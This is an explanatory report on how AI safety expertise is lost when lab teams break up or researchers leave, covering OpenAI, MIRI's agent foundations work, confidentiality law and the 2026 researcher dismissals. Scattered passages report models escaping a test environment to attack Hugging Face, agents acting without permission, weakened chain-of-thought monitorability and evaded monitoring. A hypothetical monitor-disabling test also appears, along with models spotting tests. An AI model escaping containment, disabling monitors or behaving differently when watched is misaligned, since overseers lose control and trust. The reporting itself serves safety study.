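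In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. According to the newspaper, senior staff in existing teams had taken over separate subjects, including biology and cybersecurity, as part of a "streamlining" before the company sold shares to the public.

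OpenAI denied disbanding its preparedness team. It said that cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI that improves itself each had their own research leader. All three leaders report to Jain, the head of safety. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) corrected its own story and reported that the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro, whom OpenAI had hired earlier that year, no longer led the team. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report.

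The two accounts partly agree. Constantin, who covered the dispute for The Next Web, notes that OpenAI does not deny having different people responsible for different subjects. The accounts differ on whether those people still form a team. Constantin's original article concluded that "no single team now holds the whole picture", to which OpenAI could answer that Jain does. Neither account covers whether the specialists still meet, compare methods and question each other's conclusions, which is what matters for institutional knowledge.

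On 18 August, OpenAI told reporters that it had rated an unreleased model, Astra, a "Critical" cybersecurity risk under the framework (Fortune, 2026). The company had committed to pausing development at that level, and it stopped training for two weeks. So the framework still affected the company's decisions after the reported break-up, which is a strong point in favour of codification. But a cybersecurity specialist could have made the Astra rating without much help from biologists. A model that was moderately dangerous in several ways at once would be a better test of whether anybody still combines the assessments.

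### The case for integration

OpenAI's managers argue that safety researchers are more effective when they work as part of model development. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff in July 2026 that the company was training and releasing models much faster, which made safety work harder to coordinate. He wanted safety to have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and products. Calcalist reported that Brockman defended the changes to Preparedness in similar terms.

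The isolated laboratories that Knott and Vinokurova studied, and the work on convolutional networks that stalled after AT&T's break-up, give this argument some support. A safety researcher who works beside the people training a model will hear about problems that never reach a written report, and can show those colleagues how to test for other problems. If the researcher later leaves, someone who stays may know how to continue the work.

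Independence did not help the Superalignment team much, either. It had its own leaders and agenda but could not get the computing power it wanted. Even when a separate team reaches the right conclusion, the people who build models may not have time to act on it.

Integration is harder to defend for research that no current product needs. Superalignment studied how to supervise systems that did not yet exist, so stopping the work would not delay any release. Its former members could spend two years on useful, urgent problems with the next model and gradually forget how to do the longer-term research. Their managers might not notice the loss until they needed that research. A safety researcher who reports to someone responsible for progress on models may also find it awkward to recommend a delay.

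Gizmodo offers the charitable explanation that a young industry keeps moving its safety staff because it is still learning where it needs them, and it found no direct evidence that OpenAI had reorganised to release products faster. That seems fair, but a company that reorganises every few months loses knowledge even if each change is sensible, because people need time to learn whom to ask. OpenAI could reduce this loss by publishing who is responsible for each commitment and each long-term line of research. In April 2025 it did not even publish the names of its Safety Advisory Group's members.

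### Teams that leave or move together

OpenAI had already lost a large group of safety researchers before it created any of these teams. In late 2020 Dario Amodei, its vice-president of research, left to start Anthropic. Several colleagues went too, including Tom Brown, who was lead author on the GPT-3 paper, and Chris Olah, who had led OpenAI's interpretability research. They could keep working with people they knew, under leaders who shared their agenda. Like the founders of the disk drive spin-outs, they could also decide what the new company would work on.

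OpenAI kept its code, computers and unpublished results, but lost people who knew how to use them together. It later regained some of that knowledge from publications. Gao and colleagues based their networks for reading GPT-4 on a design that Anthropic's interpretability team had published in 2023, and improved on it. OpenAI had evidently rebuilt its expertise in the subject, which took about three years, although it might have been quicker if it had given the subject priority.

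Superalignment's members split up in 2024. Leike and Kirchner went to Anthropic, Sutskever started a company, and others stayed at OpenAI. Anthropic was already able to hire departing researchers and had enough money and computing power for large-scale alignment research. A safety researcher who left OpenAI in 2020 would have had few places to continue such work. The earlier departure of Anthropic's founders hurt OpenAI, but it probably made later departures less damaging to the field.

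This comparison makes group departures look somewhat better than they are, because Anthropic became one of the most successful companies in AI, and a group that left together and failed would attract much less attention. Anthropic's founders were also unusually senior and could raise the money to train their own models. Most safety teams could not do this even if every member wanted to leave.

Google is moving a team instead of breaking it up. In 2026 it began transferring its 90-person AI responsibility team from Google DeepMind, its main AI laboratory, to global affairs, the division that deals with governments and public policy. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* reports fears that the team will lose access, independence and the ability to detect threats.

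If the 90 people move together, they can keep their files, their agenda and most of their working relationships with each other. They are more likely to lose their relationships with the researchers who train Google's models. Even if Google guarantees them access to every new model, they may miss casual remarks about odd test results that would have helped them decide what to investigate.

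## MIRI's turn away from technical research

MIRI announced that it was giving up most of its technical research, whereas OpenAI maintained that other teams would carry on the work of the safety teams it broke up. MIRI's two most influential researchers, Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, stayed, so people at MIRI can still explain many of the old decisions. But both now work mainly on other things, and MIRI has never published most of what it learned between 2017 and 2020.

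MIRI began to scale back its alignment research in late 2020 and turned to communications and governance in 2023. Malo Bourgon, its chief operating officer, became chief executive on a trial basis in February 2023 and officially in June, and MIRI announced the change in October. Soares, who had led the institute, became president, and Yudkowsky became chair of the board. A strategy update in the first week of January 2024 put policy and communications ahead of research. MIRI's *June 2024 Newsletter* (2024), dated 14 June, announced that the agent foundations team would leave at the end of the month and that its members would continue as independent researchers.

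MIRI turned away from technical research mainly because it had concluded, by the end of 2024, that alignment research, its own and everyone else's, had "gone far too slowly to prevent disaster". It thought only governments could prevent disaster, by suspending frontier AI research. MIRI's staff had also found the public much more willing to listen than they expected. A lack of money does not seem to have forced the decision, since MIRI expected to end 2024 with $16 million, enough for just over two years.

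MIRI praised the team's "stellar work" when it let the team go. Its leaders had considered giving the researchers a different focus, or making them an independent group that used MIRI's legal and financial structure, as AI Impacts did. One reader objected that a pause in AI development is only useful if somebody uses the extra time, so MIRI should want this research to continue. An employee, who personally thought the research did more good than harm, replied that MIRI's leaders did not have enough hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it. During the 2025 fundraiser, another employee, also giving a personal view, called the team "a slam dunk at the time" and said many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency.

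### The published theory

Agent foundations is the mathematical study of agents, meaning things that have goals, form beliefs and choose actions. Textbook theory usually puts the agent outside the world it acts on, like a chess player who can see the whole board and can't be changed by any move. A robot in a real building, however, is part of the world it has to reason about. Its memory is too small to hold a complete model of the building, and it may be able to rewrite its own program. The problem of embedded agency is how to describe such an agent mathematically.

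Suppose the robot can replace its program with a more intelligent one. It needs to know whether the new program will keep the old one's safety rules, but it can't predict in detail what something more intelligent will do. Researchers call this the tiling problem. A safety property tiles if agents that have it would keep it when they modify themselves.

MIRI first studied tiling in formal logic, where it ran into a result called Löb's theorem. Imagine an agent that acts only when it can prove, from a set of axioms T, that the action is safe. It wants to build a successor that follows the same rule. To approve the successor, it would have to prove from T that:

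if T proves that an action is safe, then the action is safe.

By Löb's theorem, a consistent theory T can prove "if T proves this action safe, then it is safe" only if T already proves the action safe. The agent can't check every action its successor might take. It could approve a successor that used weaker axioms, but each later successor would then need still weaker ones.

Abram Demski, who worked on the team until it left, described later attempts in *Seeking Collaborators* (Demski, 2024). One gave agents a device that predicts the result of any computation, including their own. Such a device makes trust easy but does not seem physically possible. Another attempt used logical induction, a method developed mainly by Scott Garrabrant for assigning sensible probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. This approach has produced one limited tiling result so far.

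An outsider can recover most of this theory. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein) sets out the original problems, and "Embedded Agency" (Garrabrant and Demski, expanded in 2020) is a long introduction. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* page lists posts on that problem going back to 2013. Some related discussion was on Arbital and the Agent Foundations forum, which have both since closed.

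The purpose of a result is harder to recover. In 2018 Soares apologised that his academic papers did "a pretty bad job of saying what I was previously confused about". He kept meeting people who had read MIRI's papers and badly misunderstood why MIRI did the research. A mathematician can check a theorem without knowing its purpose, but would struggle to choose the next one to prove. Demski looks for both mathematical and philosophical skill in the people he trains, according to *Abram Demski*, a page from MATS, a programme that pairs junior researchers with mentors. He warns that someone with only mathematical skill might not see which assumptions and theorems are worth having.

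Even published work is easy to miss. Payor (2025), in *Working through a small tiling result*, suggested that an agent could prove that safety proofs will exist in the future instead of proving safety directly. Payor knew of someone who had proposed the idea 13 years earlier, and asked readers for other references.

### The research of 2017 to 2020

Outsiders know much less about the engineering programme that MIRI started in 2017. Most modern AI systems learn by gradient descent, which makes many small adjustments to a network to reduce its errors. The resulting network can be very capable, but nobody designed its inner workings or fully understands them. MIRI wanted a method as general as gradient descent that would produce systems people could understand and direct. It also wanted to build small, transparent pieces of a thinking system and to test some of the deeper alignment problems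 in software.

In 2018 MIRI disclosed that the ideas came from Soares, Yudkowsky and Benya Fallenstein, who had begun a forerunner of the work about three years earlier. They wrote much of the code in Haskell, a programming language closely linked to mathematical logic, and MIRI hired Edward Kmett, a well-known Haskell developer. The institute had previously needed an unusual type of mathematician, but Soares believed it had finally learned how to turn the work of good engineers into research progress.

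None of the researchers expected the work to end soon. A year later MIRI reported steady progress but disappointing results. Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (December 2020) that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the research, and others moved on to different experiments.

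Most of what an outsider can learn about the programme is in the 2018 and 2020 updates, which cover its aims, tools and outcome and some of the people involved. They don't include the code, the experiments or where the researchers got stuck. Readers can't work these out from MIRI's other publications of the period either, because MIRI warned that its public work did not represent its research as a whole.

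MIRI kept its research secret partly because a better understanding of how AI systems pursue goals might also help people build more powerful ones. Researchers also reported thinking more freely when they knew their ideas would stay private. Soares considered the early results too confused to help anyone else. He compared them to the laboratory notes of the physicist Michael Faraday, which James Clerk Maxwell later turned into a few equations. MIRI would explain its ideas once it had something as clear as those equations.

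This plan depended on the research lasting long enough to produce results. Nobody outside MIRI can read its notes from 2017 to 2020 and try to improve on them, as Maxwell could with Faraday's work. In 2018, Soares listed five drawbacks of secrecy, including less feedback and more difficulty in hiring, but he did not list the loss of the results if the programme stopped. He also argued that secrecy let MIRI decide later what to release and to whom. That option loses value as staff leave, because someone has to find the code, get it running and explain what it was meant to show.

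Deciding whether to publish the notes now would also be hard. If the basic idea was wrong, the notes are probably harmless and could save somebody years of work. If the idea was right but MIRI carried it out badly, the notes would be more useful and also more likely to help someone build a dangerous system.

### Why the approaches failed

Soares gave three possible explanations for the failure: MIRI had done the work badly, the problem was too hard, or the theory was flawed. He did not know which was true. A successor would need to know, because they would have reason to try again if the work had been done badly, but not if the theory was flawed. Soares and others still had some hope for the theory.

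Some of the knowledge a successor would most want therefore never existed. As with Fogbank, a successor might learn from the old code what its makers can't explain, so the unpublished code is more valuable than an interview about it.

In 2020 MIRI lost hope in the engineering programme. In 2024 its leaders made a separate judgment, that agent foundations was unlikely to produce significant results in time. Outsiders can easily confuse the two. MIRI did not conclude in either case that the mathematics was wrong, and the 2024 judgment depends on a forecast of AI progress that anyone can dispute without having worked there.

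Some of the researchers' more detailed judgement is on record but can be hard to find. In the comments on *Seeking Collaborators*, a reader asked how important the obstacle from Löb's theorem was. Demski answered that he had lost interest in that approach. He thought results based on probabilities could be strong enough, and that it made more sense to prove safety properties of a whole system than to prove each action safe. Someone who read only the early papers could spend months on an obstacle that Demski no longer considers central.

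*Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions* is an edited transcript of an online conversation in September 2021. It preserves some of Yudkowsky's judgement by showing how he answered other people. But the editors removed some passages and left most of the other participants anonymous, so a reader with a follow-up question often wouldn't know whom to ask. When MIRI announced the agent foundations team's departure, one reader asked for a post-mortem of the team's work, but MIRI does not appear to have published one.

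### Demski's work after MIRI

Demski had less time for research well before his job at MIRI ended. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Demski (2024) wrote on 8 August that discussions about the team's future had taken up much of his research time in the first half of the year, followed by grant applications and a job search. If "much" meant half, he lost about three months. MIRI at least involved him in the decision, unlike Microsoft, which gave its Silicon Valley researchers no warning. But the discussions took time that the team could have used to finish work or write down what it knew.

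He had been out of work for just over a month and had no funding. He set up a page where readers could pay him directly, then mostly stopped worrying about money so he could get back to research. People inside and outside MIRI had advised him to continue what he was doing.

Demski also wanted to work more openly. Secret research had left him somewhat burned out, partly because he never knew what MIRI would do if it found something good. He thought the lack of outside feedback had slowed the research, although MIRI had predicted in 2018 that secrecy would speed it up. His view carries some weight because he had seen the policy in practice, but he had just lost his job and may not be the most neutral judge of MIRI's methods.

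In November 2024 he still had no funding. He wrote that he knew of nobody else who had worked on tiling and still did, so the project would stall if he left. Many results were also unpublished, including his work with Martín Soto on how agents should decide when they can't finish all the relevant calculations.

Demski responded by mentoring four newcomers, unpaid, from January to April 2025 through AI Safety Camp, a research programme that asked for ten hours a week. He reported in *Understanding trust project update* (Demski, 2026) that two of them, Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport, had become co-authors of a paper he had drafted in 2024. The group's weekly meetings continued after the programme ended. So within a year of leaving MIRI, Demski had passed on at least some of what he knew, mostly by working with people.

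He found recording it harder. He taped most of the meetings, hoping to publish them as a guide to his research, but he disliked listening to himself and put off the editing. In January 2026 he began uploading the videos, barely edited, and described them as a thorough snapshot of his thinking in spring 2025. Writing went better, and in November 2025 he published a post every day at a writing retreat, covering many subjects he had long wanted to write about.

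By then he had found funding for 2025 and 2026 and published a second paper, which made the theory a little more realistic. The first paper treated self-modification as a special kind of action whose effects the agent knows for certain. In the second, any action might disrupt the agent's reasoning, as dropping a heavy object might damage a robot's computer. MATS lists him as a research scientist at an organisation called AFFINE.

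At least one of Demski's old intellectual partnerships seems to have survived. He wrote in 2026 that most of his hope for the research came from a new theory of concepts by Sam Eisenstat, another former MIRI researcher. Garrabrant has left less of a public record. Demski is the easiest member of the team to follow because he continued the research and wrote about it, so his experience probably makes the team's dispersal look better than it was.

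One supporter of the team drafted an open letter against the split but never published it. After talking to the researchers, the supporter decided they would be better off in their own organisation, where they could raise money and set their own agenda. That may be right in the long run, and Demski did eventually find funding. But in June 2024, only weeks before leaving MIRI, the team had not agreed on a leader or an agenda. FHI's governance team, by contrast, left Oxford as a working group.

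### What senior staff still know

Soares and Yudkowsky can still say who proposed an idea, what MIRI hoped it would achieve and when MIRI gave up that hope. They also continued to evaluate research for some time after they stopped doing much of it. In 2023 MIRI's board gave Soares, Yudkowsky and Bourgon each a budget for technical research, because they disagreed about which directions were most promising. MIRI still funds a small amount of this work, so their experience is somewhat useful there.

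MIRI researchers who no longer do technical research may lose their skill at it, which fades with disuse. Their judgement may also become outdated without their noticing, because they see fewer new results and have fewer colleagues to correct them. Newcomers can no longer learn from them by working together on the same problem. Until 2018, MIRI had hired only people whose research taste, their sense of which questions were worth asking, was extremely close to its own. Soares and Yudkowsky may still have that taste, but they will not pass it on by explaining it in interviews.

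MIRI could have kept more of its research skill in use. In a footnote to the January 2024 strategy update, a staff member who disagreed with the new priorities argued that research was still what MIRI did best. They proposed using its agent foundations experience to develop theory that regulators could use in safety standards. This would have kept the researchers in practice while serving the new strategy. It might not have worked, since tiling results were far from giving practical advice, and the team left six months later.

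In 2018 Soares mentioned that he had stumbled on a solution to the original version of the tiling problem and promised a paper "soon. Or, at least, eventually." The paper does not seem to have appeared, and Demski did not mention the solution when he surveyed the subject six years later. Soares might still be able to write it up from memory or old notes, and asking him to try would be a small test of how much MIRI's senior staff still know. If he can't, someone else will have to solve the problem again.

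## What departing lab staff may not or cannot take with them

Demski could continue his research after leaving MIRI because much of the theory was public and he needed no special equipment. Researchers who leave a frontier lab often have neither advantage. Contracts and trade secret law forbid them from disclosing some of what they know. Other knowledge is legal to share but of little use without the company's models, tools and computers. The company can waive the legal restrictions, but that alone does not help a researcher who can no longer run the model.

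### What the law protects

AI companies generally require staff to sign confidentiality agreements, which normally still apply after they leave and often cover everything the company treats as non-public. Trade secret law is narrower, but it can apply even to information a contract doesn't cover. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, information is a trade secret if its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret and it is valuable because others don't know it. California's law is similar. American courts have generally treated taking a trade secret in memory much like taking it in a copied file.

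Knowledge that an approach failed can be a trade secret. The official comment to the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, the model law most American states adopted, gives the example of long and expensive research proving that a process will not work, which could be valuable to a competitor. A former employee may therefore have no right to tell a successor why a team gave up on an approach.

Employees keep their general skill and experience. In *Faccenda Chicken v Fowler* (1986), the English Court of Appeal let a former sales manager use what he knew about his old employer's customers, delivery routes and prices because the information was not secret enough to count as a trade secret. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive expressly lets employees keep using experience and skills they acquired honestly in their normal work.

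A safety researcher's knowledge of how to design a fair test is a skill, while knowledge of which prompts made an unreleased model fail is information about that model. Much research judgement falls between the two, because people develop hunches by looking at particular results. Tacit knowledge in the narrow sense, which people can't put into words, is probably the safest to take. California requires a company suing over a trade secret to identify it with reasonable particularity, which is hard to do for a feel for good experiments.

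Employers usually own the code and documents that staff write as part of their jobs, even when the material is not secret, and employment contracts usually assign inventions to the employer as well. California lets employees keep an invention they made entirely on their own time, without the employer's equipment or secrets, unless it relates to the employer's business or planned research. A test of AI models that an OpenAI researcher wrote at home would therefore probably still belong to OpenAI.

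The law on non-compete clauses, which stop people from working for a rival for a time after they leave, varies most from place to place. California has refused to enforce them against ordinary employees since the 19th century, and since 2024 it has treated them as void no matter where the employee signed. British courts enforce them if they are no wider than the employer reasonably needs to protect a legitimate interest. The British government proposed a three-month limit in 2023 and consulted on reform again in late 2025. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind was holding some British staff to non-competes of up to a year while continuing to pay them. By the time these non-competes end, much of what those researchers know about particular models may be out of date.

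### OpenAI's exit agreements and the right to warn

A non-disparagement clause is a promise not to criticise a former employer, even with facts already public. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign one with no end date. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. Those who refused could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo refused, and estimated that the equity he expected to lose was about 85% of his family's net worth.

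Sam Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he had not known about the clause, and that he was embarrassed by it. Piper then published company documents with Altman's signature that gave OpenAI similar powers over equity. Within days OpenAI told former staff that it would not cancel their equity, and released them from the non-disparagement terms unless the company had also promised not to disparage them. It did not release them from their confidentiality obligations.

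The non-disparagement agreements could have suppressed some of what a successor would want to hear, even though they were not aimed at technical know-how. An honest account of why a team failed often includes criticism of its managers. For example, a former member of Superalignment who explained a research failure by saying that the team never got its promised computing power would also be disparaging OpenAI.

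In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*, in the South China Morning Post, reports their complaint that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns outside their companies. They asked companies to drop non-disparagement terms that cover concerns about risk, set up an anonymous way to report such concerns to the board, regulators and an independent organisation, and support open criticism. They also asked companies not to retaliate against staff who publicly share confidential information about risks after other channels have failed. But the signatories accepted that companies could still protect their trade secrets, and they did not ask for a right to share research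 methods.

### Whistleblower laws

Lawmakers have since given some of these requests legal force. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. In the EU, the general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

| | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees of frontier developers whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | Workers and contractors, including former ones |
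| What they may report | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | Breaches of the AI Act |
| Whom they may tell | The state attorney general, federal authorities, their managers, and colleagues with authority to investigate | The company's internal channel or the authorities, and the public in limited cases |

California's act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It bars contracts that prevent covered employees from reporting such risks, and it requires the largest developers to offer an anonymous internal reporting channel. The act refers to employees, so whether it protects people who have already left is less certain than under the European directive. A federal rule lets people disclose trade secrets in confidence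 to officials or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law.

These laws don't cover the sharing of research know-how. A researcher who believes that a model is about to cause a disaster can tell California's attorney general, but one who knows that a way of testing models seems promising and wastes six months has no danger or lawbreaking to report. Neither law treats outside evaluators or university researchers, who could make the most use of the information, as official recipients.

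### Knowledge that needs the company's equipment

Some expertise loses most of its value outside the company even if nobody objects to sharing it. Tomek Korbak, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026, worked on chain-of-thought monitorability. A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, and it is monitorable if people or other models can detect problems by reading it. The three co-authored a paper on it in July 2025 with researchers from across the industry. Anyone can use the paper's general argument that such monitoring helps but may be fragile.

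At OpenAI, Korbak helped look for the root cause of a drop in monitorability in Astra-class models. He presumably remembers which explanations the team tested and which ones the tests didn't rule out. To check any of these explanations, another lab would need the models, earlier versions saved during training, and OpenAI's records of how it trained them. Without these, the lab could only look for the same cause in a different model, where that cause may not exist.

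Internal logs are also hard to replace. The safety organisations METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's internal monitoring system for three weeks in July and August 2026. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026), METR reported vulnerabilities in a past version of the system. OpenAI replied that it had patched those affecting the version in use, and METR said it had not evaluated that claim. A former employee would similarly know about old weaknesses but be unable to see whether they remain.

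Rare failures also take a large budget to find. If a model misbehaves with probability p in each run, the chance of seeing it happen at least once in n independent runs is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

It takes about 1,500 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that happens twice in 1,000 runs, and about 30,000 for one that happens once in 10,000. At $2 a run, the cost rises from $3,000 to $60,000, and the researcher may end up with only one example to study. A frontier lab can spend this on every version of a model, but an independent researcher might be able to afford it only once.

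A competitor can offer departing staff comparable models and computers, but is also the employer most likely to provoke a lawsuit if they say too much. Universities and non-profits pose less of a commercial threat but usually can't run the experiments. Researchers can use freely available models to study general questions about how AI systems behave, though not to study a fault in one company's system.

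### What the author of a safety test could carry

Suppose a researcher at a frontier lab builds a test of whether an AI agent will switch off the software that monitors it. The agent gets programming tasks that go faster without the monitor, and the researcher counts how often it turns the monitor off. More than two cases in 1,000 runs trigger a review. Two earlier versions of the test failed because the model detected the test and left the monitor on. The researcher then leaves for another organisation.

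| Part of the work | May carry | May not carry | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| General method | Published methods and skill in designing tests | Unpublished techniques that the company keeps secret | New ideas that grew out of confidential results |
| Thresholds | Limits in the company's public safety framework | The internal limit of two in 1,000 | A similar limit that the researcher sets independently in the new job |
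| Failed variants | Failures the company has published | A list of the failed versions and their results | Steering new colleagues away from a version without saying why |
| Code | Code the company has released, under its licence | All other code | A new program written from memory |
| Results | Published scores | Scores of unreleased models | A general remark that models often recognise tests |

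A strict contract could forbid departing staff from taking several of the unclear items, and the former employer's written permission could allow them to take almost anything.

The failed variants are probably the most serious loss. New colleagues could reinvent the general method in a few weeks, and would need their own code and thresholds for a different model anyway, but they would not know that the two obvious designs had already failed. If the researcher only tells them not to bother with those designs, they won't have the evidence to judge whether a newer model would also recognise the test. The old employer would also find it hard to detect such a remark, so people who strictly respect their agreements may pass on less than people who don't.

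A researcher can avoid much of this problem by publishing before leaving, but only if the company agrees. Fortune (2024) reported that Miles Brundage had complained that OpenAI increasingly restricted what he could say in published research. Two months earlier, Kokotajlo had told Fortune that people there who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI faced a "chilling effect", and that the communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what was appropriate to publish. Both men had left dissatisfied, but they had worked on different subjects and described a similar change.

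### The October 2026 dismissals

OpenAI's dismissal of Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni shows how hard it can be to tell which conversations a company allows. Korbak was METR's contact at OpenAI. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

On 1 September 2026, The Information published an article about a secret technique behind the model Astra. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) describes the technique as a design that improves the model's performance but makes its reasoning harder for people to see. OpenAI reportedly treated the article as a possible leak and began looking for the source. The Wall Street Journal later reported that security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their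 personal phones. According to EconoTimes' summary of that report, the staff found that some of the three had used disappearing messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. OpenAI considered Signal unapproved but said using it was not the only reason for the dismissals.

When the news broke on 1 October, OpenAI said that the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). It later told Forlini (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026) that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations. OpenAI did not connect the dismissals with METR or the Hugging Face investigation, and it denied that the dismissals had anything to do with safety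 concerns or speaking out. It has not said publicly what the information was.

The researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their side in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies on 8 October. They deny being the source for The Information, and point out that the article damaged their own attempts to get companies to agree on limits to designs that are hard to monitor. They also believe that they never dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required.

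The three describe different reasons for their dismissals. Korbak says OpenAI told him, verbally and not in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. Wang says the company objected that she had accessed an executive's email. She says she had been given access for recruiting and had asked IT to remove it, but IT failed to do so. When she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she told the executive within minutes. Balesni says OpenAI thought he talked too much to outside safety organisations, but that senior managers knew of his work with other companies.

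The two sides disagree about the rules as well as the facts. OpenAI calls its policies on sensitive information clear. Korbak and colleagues write that the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent and that OpenAI was developing its policies "in real time". Both could be right if the general policy was clear but did not fit this investigation. OpenAI could settle part of the argument by publishing the rules that applied to contact with METR, which would not require revealing what anyone shared.

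Because the messages disappeared, the researchers may no longer be able to prove that they discussed only public ideas, even if they did. Any useful technical advice in those chats is also lost to the colleagues who took over the researchers' work. A company that wants a record of such conversations has to provide an approved channel that outside researchers are willing to use.

The three fear that their abrupt dismissal will discourage remaining staff from raising concerns or working closely with outside experts. They also worry that OpenAI will use the dismissal to end its work with METR or restrict what auditors can see. In September, Altman publicly promised that independent evaluators would continue to have access like that of employees, and in late October OpenAI said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

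Nobody has measured whether OpenAI's staff now say less. The main evidence comes from people with a grievance, although the mechanism they describe is plausible. Until September, staff criticised the company quite freely. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) quotes a post from 11 September in which Korbak said he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy that he was allowed to say so. It found no report linking the three researchers' public comments to their dismissal. But a cautious employee could still decide that calling METR is risky without knowing why OpenAI fired Korbak.

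OpenAI had already fired two safety researchers over alleged leaks in April 2024, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. They were Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had been on the Superalignment team, and Pavel Izmailov. Aschenbrenner said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. In that case, too, the two sides disagreed about whether ordinary consultation counted as a leak.

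### The case for secrecy

AI companies have good reasons to worry about theft. On 30 September 2026, just before the dismissals became public, OpenAI found a recording device plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. Prosecutors charged one of its engineers with trying to intercept conversations. OpenAI said it had no sign that he had improperly accessed or taken its trained models, source code or customer data (Tucker, 2026, *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device*). The charge concerns spoken conversation, so if it is true, somebody thought OpenAI's unwritten knowledge was worth stealing. Nobody has publicly linked the case to the three researchers.

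Safety research can also help people do harm. A detailed test of whether a model can assist with a biological weapon may contain dangerous instructions. An attacker who knew how METR got past OpenAI's monitoring could try the same method before OpenAI blocked it. Even a harmless test becomes less useful once developers can train their models on its questions, because a model may then pass without being any safer.

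Companies have less competitive reason to keep safety findings secret than other research, since a rival's unsafe model could harm everyone, including the company that withheld them. But a company has to show that it took reasonable steps to protect its trade secrets, so tolerating informal disclosures about safety could weaken its claim to more valuable secrets.

Safety findings and commercial secrets can also be hard to separate. If the design that makes Astra perform better also makes its reasoning harder to monitor, competitors who read a full explanation of the safety problem would learn how to build a stronger model. OpenAI could instead publish how far monitorability fell and which tests detected the drop, but leave out the design. Other companies would then know what to check in their own models, but would still have to find the cause themselves.

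## What former lab staff have published since leaving

Confidentiality agreements have not stopped former staff of AI companies from writing for the public. Most of them describe how a company made its decisions or predict what AI will do next, and a researcher who wanted to continue their old work would find little to use. Their writing can release four kinds of knowledge:

- *Decisions and culture*: how a company chose what to do, and how people there worked.
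- *Forecasts*: how AI will develop and what harm it may do.
- *Policy proposals*: what companies or governments should change.
- *Technical know-how*: methods, results and failed attempts that another researcher could use.

Of eight well-known pieces published since May 2024, five are mainly about decisions and culture, and three are mainly forecasts.

| Author and former employer | Piece | Date | Main content | Also contains |
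|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike, OpenAI | Thread on X | May 2024 | Decisions and culture | |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner, OpenAI | "Situational Awareness" | June 2024 | Forecast | Policy |
| Miles Brundage, OpenAI | Essay on leaving | October 2024 | Decisions and culture | Policy |
| Steven Adler, OpenAI | Post on X | January 2025 | Forecast | |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, OpenAI, and co-authors | "AI 2027" | April 2025 | Forecast | |
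| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic | Letter to colleagues | February 2026 | Decisions and culture | |
| Zoë Hitzig, OpenAI | Essay in The New York Times | February 2026 | Decisions and culture | Forecast, policy |
| David Robinson, OpenAI | Essay in The Atlantic | October 2026 | Decisions and culture | Forecast, policy |

Some of these labels are debatable. Adler's post, for example, is as much a statement of why he was worried as a prediction. Forecasts fill many more pages than any other category, because "Situational Awareness" runs to 165 pages and most of the other pieces are short.

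### David Robinson on trial and error

On 3 October 2026, two days after news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, David Robinson published an essay explaining why he had left the company after three and a half years. He had led transparency work on the safety team, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026). Japan Today's *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants* reports that he oversaw the safety reports for 12 product launches and led the drafting of the Preparedness Framework. In that job he turned what OpenAI's researchers knew into documents that outsiders could read, and his essay covers matters that do not belong in a launch report.

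OpenAI looks for problems in its models and improves its safeguards in response, an approach it calls iterative deployment. Robinson argued that because this approach involves learning from failures, it "guarantees periodic failures", and that these get bigger as the systems become more capable. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), his examples included the attack on Hugging Face and OpenAI's later discoveries of other agents acting without permission.

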